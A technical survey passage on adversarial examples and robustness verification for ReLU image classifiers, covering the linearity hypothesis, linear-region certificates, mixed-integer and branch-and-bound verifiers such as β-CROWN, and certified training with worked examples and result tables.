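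In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in improbable pockets scattered densely through the input space, and that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks makes these pockets possible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers build ReLU and maxout networks from linear pieces to make them easy to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly where the sigmoid is nearly straight. If a network behaves like a linear classifier near an input, tiny changes to many of the input's coordinates can add up to a large change in the score, as they do for linear classifiers in high dimensions.

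The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier, which is a linear classifier with ten classes, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%.

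Goodfellow and colleagues also generated adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested two other models on them: a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near learned centres. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF and maxout networks. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks learn something close to the linear classifier for the same data, though they acknowledged that this does not explain every mistake.

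### What a successful attack can establish

A successful gradient-sign step puts an upper bound on the exact radius and shows that the gradient at the input gives a harmful direction. But the step can succeed even if the network isn't linear along the way, because the attack checks only the class at the end of the step.

In the running example, the attack lowers both coordinates by ε. The table compares the actual margin with the margin predicted from the gradient at (1, 1).

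| Step ε | Predicted margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

At ε = 0.9 the attack succeeds although the linear prediction is still positive, so it succeeds only because the network is not linear. The gradient gives the best attack direction, since no perturbation smaller than 5/6 changes the decision in any direction, but the linear prediction overestimates the distance to the decision boundary. This error doesn't prevent an attack, which needs only the direction, but it makes the linear prediction unusable as a certificate.

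Goodfellow and colleagues give more direct evidence by plotting the ten class scores for one MNIST image as ε varies. The scores follow several visibly straight segments rather than a single line, and the misclassifications persist over wide ranges of ε. This persistence counts against the view that adversarial examples lie in small scattered pockets, at least for that image and direction.

### Tilted boundaries

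Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that linearity alone does not produce adversarial examples. They constructed two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Following the gradient until its decision changes turns the right half grey, and a person would also see the resulting image as between the two classes. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, although it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

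They also enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. An SVM had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. The Euclidean perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of the test images grew from 4.6 to 31, but the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes. Having 50 times as many pixels did not make the classifier noticeably easier to fool.

Like *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, they blame a tilted boundary that passes close to the data. Tilting the boundary toward a direction in which the data hardly vary barely affects which side of it the data fall on. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another. Increasing the tilt toward the second direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of normally distributed points, but shrinks the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth.

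Overfitting can cause such a tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black-and-white training images with pure noise, a regularised SVM stayed within 3 degrees of the direction joining the class means. An unregularised SVM fitted every noisy image and ended up 87 degrees away. Barely visible noise could then change its decisions. A more extreme case was a classifier trained on MNIST after whitening, a linear preprocessing step that rescales all directions to equal variance. Its test error was 1.5%, but perturbations of about 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to make it misclassify images.

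Tanay and Griffin suspect that a nonlinear version of tilting affects deep networks, whose adversarial perturbations also look like faint noise. This remains a hypothesis, since all their experiments use linear classifiers. Tilting is also compatible with approximate linearity, because a tilted boundary can be perfectly flat. It would explain why the ratio of margin to gradient norm is small, but determining whether that ratio is close to a network's exact radius requires measurements on networks.

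### Every affine piece along a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) made such measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* with an algorithm called ExactLine. The algorithm finds every point on a line segment between two inputs where the network passes from one affine piece to another.

ExactLine works through the layers in order. An affine map turns a segment into another segment, so it adds no breakpoints. At a ReLU layer, if a neuron's input is p at one end of the segment and r at the other, and p and r have opposite signs, the neuron switches at the fraction p/(p − r) of the way along. ExactLine cuts the segment at all these points and sends each part through the next layer separately. In the running example, the second neuron's input goes from −0.5 at (1, 1) to 0.4 at (0.1, 0.1), so it switches 5/9 of the way along, at a step of 0.5.

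With l ReLU layers of d neurons each, a segment has at most on the order of dˡ linear pieces, which is polynomial in d for a fixed number of layers. On a typical segment, most neurons never switch between active and inactive, and ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with over 60,000 neurons. Exact analysis is feasible because a segment is one-dimensional, whereas a perturbation ball has as many dimensions as the input.

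Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, on the segment from a test image to its gradient-sign adversarial example. The segment crossed many linear pieces, whereas it would lie in one if the network were exactly linear over that distance. They divided the number of pieces per unit of length by the same measure in a random direction. In one set of results, the median ratio for normally trained networks was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76. The attack direction was therefore less linear than a random one for about three quarters of the images.

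They conclude that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation. The results do show that no single affine piece contains both the image and its adversarial example. But the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues needs only approximate linearity, and they had already plotted scores with several linear segments. A network can be almost linear along a path that crosses hundreds of pieces if each crossing changes the gradient only slightly.

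Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in each piece along the segment, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250%. This is evidence against approximate linearity, but it measures changes in the whole gradient, and the attack depends only on the slope in one direction. In the running example, the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (3, 0), a difference of 158% of its original Euclidean length. Averaged over a step of 0.9, the difference is 70%, but the margin falls by 2.2 instead of the predicted 1.8, only 22% more. With thousands of pixels, changes in individual gradient entries could cancel even more. A more direct test would compare predicted and actual falls in the margin over a whole test set.

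Another of their experiments suggests that counting pieces exaggerates how nonlinear the network is. They computed the average gradient along the line from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test image, which researchers use to attribute a prediction to individual pixels. They then counted how many evenly spaced gradients they needed to approximate this average within 5%, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000.

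| CIFAR-10 network | Average number of pieces | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 2,583 | 137 |
| ConvMedium | 3,579 | 150 |
| ConvBig | 14,065 | 269 |

The approximation leaves out most of the pieces, so many of them must have little effect on the average. But these lines are much longer than an adversarial perturbation, and an average can be accurate even when some local errors are large.

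Robust training made the networks more linear. For the same change in input, networks trained adversarially or with DiffAI, which trains on bounds propagated through the layers, had up to five times fewer linear pieces. This is some evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. However, a nearly constant function is both linear and robust, so robustness depends on the size of the slope as well as how much it varies. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or whether being robust leads to fewer pieces.

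My reading is that the gradient is a useful guide for attacks, but nothing in these measurements justifies using it alone as a certificate.

### Certificates from one affine piece

The linear formula becomes safe if we also compute how far the affine piece extends. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, do this for networks of any depth. Within the piece containing x, every ReLU keeps its state, so the input to each neuron, even in a late layer, is an affine function v·x + a. The neuron switches where this function is zero, at distance

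|v·x + a| / ‖v‖_q.

Let d_B be the smallest of these distances over all hidden neurons, and let d_D be the radius that the linear formula gives for the local affine function. The network is affine on the ball of radius d_B around the input, so the smaller of d_B and d_D is a certified radius. If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is the exact radius, because the affine function's nearest tie between classes lies inside the piece or on its edge, where the network equals that function.

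At (1, 1) in the running example, d_B = 1/6 and d_D = 1, so the certified radius is 1/6. At (1, 0), both equal 1/2, so the certificate is exact.

When the edge is closer than the decision boundary, Croce and colleagues can extend the search into the neighbouring piece. They flip the neuron that switches at the edge, recompute the affine function and look for ties in the new piece. At (1, 1), one such step is enough. The new margin, 3x₁ − 0.5, reaches zero at distance 5/6. The next edge is farther away, at distance 1, so 5/6 is the exact distance to the decision boundary. Larger networks may have far too many neighbouring pieces to check, and Croce and colleagues stop after five.

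The exact case almost never occurs in normally trained networks, so Croce and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes both the edges of the piece and the decision boundary away from the training points. The table shows ℓ2 results for fully connected networks with 1,024 hidden neurons in total. The last three columns give average certified radii after training with the penalty.

| Data and hidden layers | Exact radius found, normal training | Exact radius found, with penalty | One piece | With neighbours | Wong and Kolter |
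|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.02% | 0.20% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 1.12% | 99.97% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.14% | 94.86% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.37% | 11.22% | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.04% | 9.90% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On traffic signs, the penalised networks were affine over almost the whole distance to the decision boundary, and the linear formula gave the exact radius at nearly every test point. With the penalty, the test error of the network with one hidden layer fell from 12.27% to 11.15%. On MNIST, the same penalty left the edges of the linear regions much closer to the inputs than the decision boundary was. For convolutional networks, the share of exact radii was at most 0.09% on all three datasets.

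Moving the edges of the linear region away from the input helps certification even when it has no visible effect on the size of the perturbations that attacks find. With a penalty only on the distance to the decision boundary, the MNIST network with one hidden layer had an average certified radius of 0.35 by Wong and Kolter's method. The full penalty, which also moves the edges away, raised this to 0.69. The perturbations an attack found averaged 1.69 in both cases.

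The exact radii on traffic signs were also used to test that attack, the Carlini–Wagner method, then considered among the strongest. Its perturbation was at least 10% larger than the exact radius at 18.5% of the 12,596 points where that radius was known, and 235% larger in the worst case.

Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, derived the same ℓ2 certificate, which they call the simplex certificate. They emphasise its speed, since one forward pass gives the affine piece and all its edges. On an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, it took 0.0037 seconds, compared with 0.73 for Fast-Lin and 1.26 for a version of CROWN. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, the times were 0.039, 12.7 and 20.7 seconds. They copied the slower methods' times from the original papers, so hardware differences may explain part of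 the gap, but probably not a factor of 200 or more.

### How many pieces trained networks have

The usefulness of these certificates depends on how close the input is to the nearest edge of its linear piece. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that typical networks have far fewer pieces along lines and planes through the input space than the maximum possible number. That maximum grows exponentially with depth, so a deep network that came near it could have extremely small pieces.

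Along a line, a new piece begins only where some neuron's input crosses zero. A neuron can create many pieces only if its input crosses zero many times, which requires steep or carefully coordinated slopes. Random initial weights rarely produce such slopes, and training does not seem to create them either. Hanin and Rolnick therefore expected roughly one piece per neuron, regardless of depth. They trained an MNIST network with three layers of 32 neurons and counted the pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. The average stayed close to 96, the number of neurons, throughout training. Randomising some of the labels, so that the network had to memorise them, raised the count only slightly.

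The predicted number of linear regions on a plane is about half the square of the number of neurons, or 4,608 for 96 neurons. For several architectures, the number counted on planes through the origin and two MNIST images started near this prediction and changed little over 20 epochs of training.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), found that the distance to the nearest edge also stays roughly constant while a network trains on MNIST. According to the summary of their theory in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), the expected distance at initialisation is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Doubling the neurons should therefore roughly halve both d_B and the certificate from one piece. In a wide network, the gradient may hardly change when one neuron switches, but this certificate still stops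 at the edge. Linear bound propagation can continue past the edge by enclosing the switching neuron between two lines. In the running example, this raises the certified radius from 1/6 to 7/12.

Listing every piece of an image classifier is still infeasible despite the low counts. For 96 neurons and 784 pixels, Hanin and Rolnick's theorem allows all 2⁹⁶ activation patterns, about 8 × 10²⁸. A network with one hidden layer of 96 neurons and random weights reaches this maximum, because 96 hyperplanes in general position in 784 dimensions divide the space into a region for every combination of sides. A line or plane passes through only a tiny fraction of these regions.

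## Exact radii on small networks and the gaps they reveal

A perturbation ball around an image can contain too many affine pieces to list, but an exact method can rule out many activation patterns at once when a quickly computed bound proves the margin is positive for all of them. If the search finishes, it gives the exact radius, which shows how much of the gap between a certified radius and the smallest perturbation an attack finds is due to the bound and how much to the attack.

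### One ReLU and its 0/1 variable

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use one to describe a ReLU network exactly. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, they add a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The output h equals max(0, z) exactly when some a satisfies

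h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ ua,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the third condition forces h to be 0, so h ≥ z holds only when z ≤ 0. The fourth condition becomes h ≤ z − l, which always holds because z is never below l. If a = 1, the fourth condition forces h to equal z, and the third has no effect because z is never above u. A stable neuron needs no such variable, since a single linear equation describes it.

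If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits on h meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. For given l and u, the exact problem therefore differs from the triangle relaxation only in requiring a to be 0 or 1.

In the running example with ε = 5/6, z₂ lies between −3 and 2. When a must be 0 or 1, the smallest margin in the ball is 0. When a can take any value from 0 to 1, the smallest margin is −1. It occurs at the input (1/6, 1/6) with a = 2/3 and h = 4/3, although z₂ is only 1/3 there.

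We can find an ℓ∞ radius directly by making ε a variable and minimising it, requiring that no coordinate changes by more than ε and that the margin is at most 0. The limits l and u must then hold for the largest perturbation we consider. The ℓ1 version is also linear, but the ℓ2 version has a quadratic objective.

### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers and specialised verifiers both search by branch and bound:

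1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the decision holds and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, evaluate the network at the input where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is zero or negative, this input is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. If it is not a counterexample, choose an unstable neuron and create two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each case and needs no relaxation.
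4. Bound the margin in each case, discard the cases with a positive bound, and repeat from step 2 on the others.

If no cases remain, the network is robust over the ball. The search must end, because a case without unstable neurons is a linear program, which a solver can settle exactly. With k unstable neurons there may be 2ᵏ such cases, but discarding a case early also removes every case that splitting it would have produced.

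The running example needs one split, on z₂:

| Case | Margin g | Lower bound over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| second neuron off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 − 2ε |
| second neuron on | 3x₁ − 0.5 | 2.5 − 3ε |

Both bounds are positive for every ε below 5/6, the exact radius found earlier. We can now measure how much of that radius each method certified at (1, 1).

| Method | Certified radius | Share of the exact radius |
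|---|---|---|
| One affine piece | 1/6 | 20% |
| Product of norms | 1/3 | 40% |
| Interval bound propagation | 1/2 | 60% |
| Triangle relaxation | 7/12 | 70% |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 2/3 | 80% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | about 0.75 | 90% |
| Triangle relaxation with one split | 5/6 | 100% |

These shares do not carry over to trained networks, which usually have many unstable neurons and more than one layer.

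### Why the limits l and u must be tight

Loose limits on a neuron's input weaken the bound in every case where the neuron has not yet been split. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 9. At z = 0, the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.9. Some early encodings used limits of −M and M, here −9 and 9, which allow an output of up to 4.5 at z = 0.

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, measured the effect of tighter limits on very small MNIST networks. They looked for the smallest ℓ1 change that made a network choose a particular wrong digit, with a score at least 20% higher than any other. Before the search, they solved two smaller mixed-integer programs per neuron to tighten its limits. This raised the share of problems solved within five minutes from 24% to 98% for networks with 54 hidden neurons, and from 7% to 67% for those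 with 70. Networks with just over 100 neurons could take an hour or more.

Their limits hold for every possible image, so they need to be computed only once per network. Tjeng and colleagues instead compute new limits for each perturbation ball, which is much smaller than the set of all possible images. They start with interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs only for neurons it can't prove to be always on or always off, because tighter limits would not change the encoding of the others.

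They tested their verifier with one feature removed at a time, using a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. The network had been trained with Wong and Kolter's bound.

| Version | Time computing limits | Time searching | Average cases explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.4 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.7 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 |
| Limits valid for all images | 1.5 s | 56 s | 650 |
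| Equal limits −M and M | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 |

The third row leaves out the 3,593 seconds spent once on computing limits that all images share. In the full method, computing the limits takes almost all the time. The solver then needed no split for more than 95% of the images.

The choice of solver also matters. On this network, the commercial solver Gurobi settled every image, while the open-source GLPK ran out of time on almost 4%.

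### Unstable neurons matter more than size

Tjeng and colleagues allowed the solver 20 minutes per image. In the table below, robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. A range means the solver left some images undecided. Adversarial training used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable on average | Time per image | Robust error |
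|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 200 | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 500 | semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Wong and Kolter's bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| MNIST, convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Wong and Kolter's bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 77.29–77.60% |

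The MNIST radius is 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 radius is 8/255. The two convolutional MNIST networks have the same architecture, but the one with more unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long. Its solver also had to check more rival classes, because the quickly computed bounds ruled out only about three of the nine on average, compared with between six and seven for the other network.

The solver ran out of time on 0.31% of images for the residual network and 16.45% for the network with one layer of 500 ReLUs, even though the residual network has over 200 times as many ReLUs. But the residual network misclassified 72.93% of test images without any perturbation, so its short solving times are no evidence that an accurate network of that size would be easy to verify.

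Small weights can make verification harder while contributing little to the network's decisions. In the network with one layer of 500 units, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's weights to zero, then rescaled the rest. Test error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The upper limit on robust error dropped from 30.81% to 18.26% because the network was much easier to certify. The lower limit rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%, so there was no sign that the network had become more robust.

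Exact results also show how often an attack fails. On convolutional networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, PGD missed 11% of the correctly classified but vulnerable images at radius 0.1 and 43% at radius 0.4. Most of the missed images had an exact radius close to the largest perturbation allowed. The attack used one random starting point per image, so a stronger version would probably have missed fewer.

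Tjeng and colleagues computed exact radii against a chosen wrong class for 100 images on two MNIST perceptrons with 20 neurons per hidden layer and ordinary training. The best ℓ∞ radius certified by Fast-Lin and similar methods was on average less than half the exact radius, and the gap was larger for the deeper network. Their exact method was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier.

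### Using the split conditions: β-CROWN

Linear-programming solvers run mainly on CPUs, and Li and colleagues consider them too slow for searches with thousands of cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead uses linear bound propagation to bound many cases at once on a GPU. Ordinary bound propagation can treat a split neuron as linear, but it does not enforce the condition that defines the case, such as z₂ ≤ 0. β-CROWN adds this condition through a multiplier.

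In the running example, suppose the second neuron is off. Since z₂ ≤ 0, adding βz₂ to the margin cannot raise it for any β ≥ 0, so

g ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(−2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5).

For ε = 1, both inputs lie between 0 and 2. With β = 0, the smallest value of the right side is 0. With β = 1/2, x₁ cancels and the right side becomes 1.5x₂ + 0.25, which is at least 0.25. The network reaches this value at (0.25, 0), so it is the true minimum for the case. β-CROWN gives every split neuron its own multiplier and adjusts the multipliers and the slopes α of the lower lines together by gradient steps. Every allowed choice of α and β gives a valid bound.

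### Choosing which neurons to split

Splitting a poorly chosen neuron doubles the number of cases and hardly improves the bound, but with good choices a few splits can settle the problem. BaBSR, a common rule for choosing neurons, uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. A slower rule called FSB tries out promising splits and compares the resulting bounds.

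Li and colleagues score each unstable neuron at the input where the linear bound is lowest. The score is the gap between the neuron's upper line and its true output there, multiplied by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound. For their two neurons with ranges [−2, 18] and [−4, 4], compared earlier, the gaps are 1 and 2 when the neurons' inputs are 8 and 0. If the coefficients are equal, the rule splits the second neuron, which has the higher score.

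The rule ignores neurons whose lower line enters the bound, because α-CROWN can already adjust that line's slope. When Li and colleagues counted the gaps for those neurons too, the average number of cases on one CIFAR-10 network rose from 578 to 43,855 among problems that both versions solved.

The next table gives the average number of cases and the average time per problem for each rule, all within α,β-CROWN.

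| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

A few hard problems dominate these averages, since the median number of cases never exceeds 52. On the Wide network, the new rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems but slower on average. FSB explored the fewest cases on every network.

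A verifier can also make several splits before computing the next bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, observed that the bound usually rises with each additional split. Their tool BMiner uses the bounds computed so far to estimate how many splits will make the bound positive, then makes that many at once. If the resulting bound is positive, BMiner searches backward for the first split that makes it positive, to avoid creating unnecessary cases. The bound occasionally falls after a split, which can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

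The tests of BMiner covered 500 problems from two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. BMiner took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, though up to 17% more in the worst case. Its speed helped it prove robustness on only nine more problems, 373 compared with 364. Oliva, a tool that looks for counterexamples first, proved robustness on only 284 but found 44 counterexamples, compared with 12 for BMiner and 7 for α,β-CROWN.

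### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every input in the ball but excludes some false solutions that a relaxation allows. In the running example at ε = 5/6, the triangle relaxation reaches its lowest margin at (1/6, 1/6) with h₂ = 4/3. The joint inequality used earlier, h₂ ≤ 0.2 − 0.2x₁ + x₂, is a cutting plane that limits h₂ to its true value of 1/3 at that point, which is why it gave the exact radius without a split.

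Cutting planes take time to find, and each one makes the later linear programs larger, so Shmuel and Katz limit them to a few neurons. Their method can add cutting planes before the first split, and a good one may avoid a split that would double the number of cases. The gain reported earlier for their method is over the basic version of Marabou, not over α,β-CROWN.

### How far the best single-neuron relaxation falls short

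No relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be tighter than the triangle relaxation, but the fast methods might still be far from that limit. Salman and colleagues tested this by computing the best bound the triangle relaxation allows. They solved linear programs for the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then for the margin against every other class. The experiments involved around 100 million computing jobs on 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

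They compared this bound with Wong and Kolter's fast bound, which avoids linear programs, and with a version that uses the fast limits for the hidden neurons but solves the last linear program exactly. The networks included perceptrons with up to nine hidden layers, and convolutional networks of various widths and depths for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives ℓ∞ radii for the MNIST perceptrons, averaged over ten images. "Certified" means trained with Wong and Kolter's bound.

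| Hidden layers | Training | Fast bound | Best triangle bound | PGD attack | Attack ÷ best bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | normal | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 1.8 |
| 2 of 100 | adversarial | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.081 | 1.9 |
| 2 of 100 | certified | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.118 | 1.4 |
| 9 of 100 | normal | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 2.2 |
| 9 of 100 | adversarial | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.095 | 3.7 |
| 9 of 100 | certified | 0.068 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 1.4 |
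| 9 of 500 | normal | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 2.7 |
| 9 of 500 | adversarial | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.129 | 4.5 |

For networks with two hidden layers, the best bound was 5% to 12% larger than the fast bound, and for those with nine it was up to 37% larger. The smallest differences are uncertain because the search for the best bound had a tolerance of 5% of the fast bound. In every row, the best bound was closer to the fast bound than to the radius found by the attack.

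For the network with nine layers of 100 units, adversarial training tripled the perturbation size PGD needed but did not double the best certified radius. Certified training brought the two figures much closer together. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues report that the attack's perturbations were 1.5 to 2 times as large as the certified radii for all three kinds of training.

These comparisons do not include exact radii, so part of each gap may come from a weak attack. A separate experiment by Salman and colleagues helps to resolve this. They ran the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues for up to an hour per image on perceptrons with two layers of 100 neurons. Their error rates allow us to divide the images that neither PGD nor the best triangle bound settled into three groups, as percentages of the test set:

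| Training | ε | Exact search found a counterexample | Still undecided | Exact search proved robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 12.93 |
| normal | 0.03 | 0.06 | 28.24 | 17.03 |
| adversarial | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.27 | 11.91 |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 0.39 | 18.12 | 27.22 |
| certified | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0 | 2.79 |
| certified | 0.3 | 2.56 | 0 | 0.32 |

For normal and adversarial training, most of the settled images in the gap are robust, but the triangle relaxation cannot certify them. With adversarial training and ε = 0.1, these images make up more than a quarter of the test set. The share may be larger, because the undecided images could also be robust.

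For certified training at ε = 0.3, most of the gap came from the attack. The fast bound failed to certify 7% of the test images even though they were robust, and the best triangle bound reduced this to 0.32%. The theoretical limit on single-neuron relaxations therefore mattered little for this network, and most of the fast bound's looseness was avoidable. Salman and colleagues give this result less weight because the network misclassified 39.22% of the unmodified images.

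A network trained to be certified with one bound may still be hard to certify with another. One example appears to be a network with one layer of 500 neurons, which Salman and colleagues list as adversarially trained. Its error figures are identical to those of a network that Tjeng and colleagues list as trained with a semidefinite bound. The best triangle bound left 60.14% of test images uncertified, while exact search left at most 30.81%. However, the bound used in training certified 372 images on which exact search's mixed-integer solver ran out of time.

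### Where exact answers are available

An exact search usually finishes when few neurons are unstable, so the solved cases are not a representative sample. The triangle relaxation loses precision only at unstable neurons, and comparisons on solved cases therefore probably understate how loose it is on the others.

Whether verification finishes depends more on how the network was trained than on how many neurons it has. For the normally trained perceptron with two layers of 100 neurons, about 41% of the test images remained undecided at ε = 0.05 after an hour each. With certified training, no images remained undecided for the same architecture, even at ε = 0.4.

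Networks with the same kind of training can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Tjeng and colleagues settled every image for an adversarially trained perceptron with two layers of 200 neurons. Salman and colleagues could not do so at the same radius for an adversarially trained perceptron half as wide, even with a longer time limit. Tjeng and colleagues trained their network with larger perturbations, of up to 0.15, and a penalty on the absolute size of the first layer's weights. Their experiment with removing small weights suggests that the penalty helped, but neither study tested this directly.

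Finding an exact radius is harder than answering a single query because binary search tests values of ε closer and closer to the radius, where the smallest margin in the ball is close to zero and even a slightly loose bound fails. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reduces repeated work by recording combinations of on and off states that the verifier has ruled out. If a combination allows no counterexample in one ball, it allows none in a smaller ball around the same input, so later queries with a smaller ε can skip it.

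On an MNIST perceptron with two layers of 256 neurons, this reduced the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of radii found within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. For the other 815 images, the radius was not found to the chosen precision of 0.001.

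## Experiments with networks trained to be certifiable

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by using gradient descent to minimise a robustness bound. The bound has to be recomputed at every training step, so bounds that need little compute have an advantage. Surprisingly, interval bound propagation (IBP), which needs the least compute and is usually the loosest, often produces better networks than tighter bounds do.

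### An MNIST network that resists attacks but has no certificate

In the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, Kolter and Mądry trained convolutional MNIST networks in three ways and tested them at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, using projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error under attack | Images IBP failed to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
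| ordinary | 1.1% | 71% | not reported |
| adversarial | 0.85% | 2.8% | 100% |
| on the IBP bound | 5.15% | 7.8% | 9.67% |

Running the attack for longer, or from random starting points, barely changed the 2.8%. Yet IBP could not certify the adversarially trained network on any test image. The uncertified share fell to 2.61% only when the radius was reduced to 0.0001, a thousandth of the original.

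The network trained on IBP, which had a slightly different architecture, made more mistakes than the adversarially trained network, both with and without an attack. But its true error over the ball must be between 7.8% and 9.67%, while for the adversarially trained network, the attack and IBP only show that the true error is between 2.8% and 100%.

### Minimising the worst-case loss

The usual classification loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), where mⱼ is the margin of the correct class over rival j. Raising any margin lowers the loss, so replacing each margin with its IBP lower bound gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball. Gradient descent can minimise this upper bound.

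Suppose (1, 1) in the running example is a training point of class A, with ε = 1/2. Its margin is 2, so the ordinary loss is 0.13. The smallest margin in the ball is 1, which makes the true worst-case loss 0.31, but IBP's lower limit is 0 and its loss is 0.69. Now lower the second neuron's bias from 0.5 to −0.5. The neuron's input then ranges from −3 to 0 instead of −2 to 1, so the neuron stays off throughout the ball. IBP's limit on the margin rises to 1 and its loss falls to 0.31. The smallest margin in this ball is still 1, but IBP can now prove it. (The exact radius also grows, from 5/6 to 1.)

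IBP ignores cancellation, so its loss also falls when the network relies less on cancellation. In the original network, reducing either neuron's weight on x₂ tightens the interval. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, training with IBP tightened the propagated intervals, while training without it did not.

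Both effects restrict what the network can compute. A neuron that stays off around a training image contributes nothing there, and a network that avoids cancellation has fewer ways to combine features. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found that certified networks have sparser activations than other networks.

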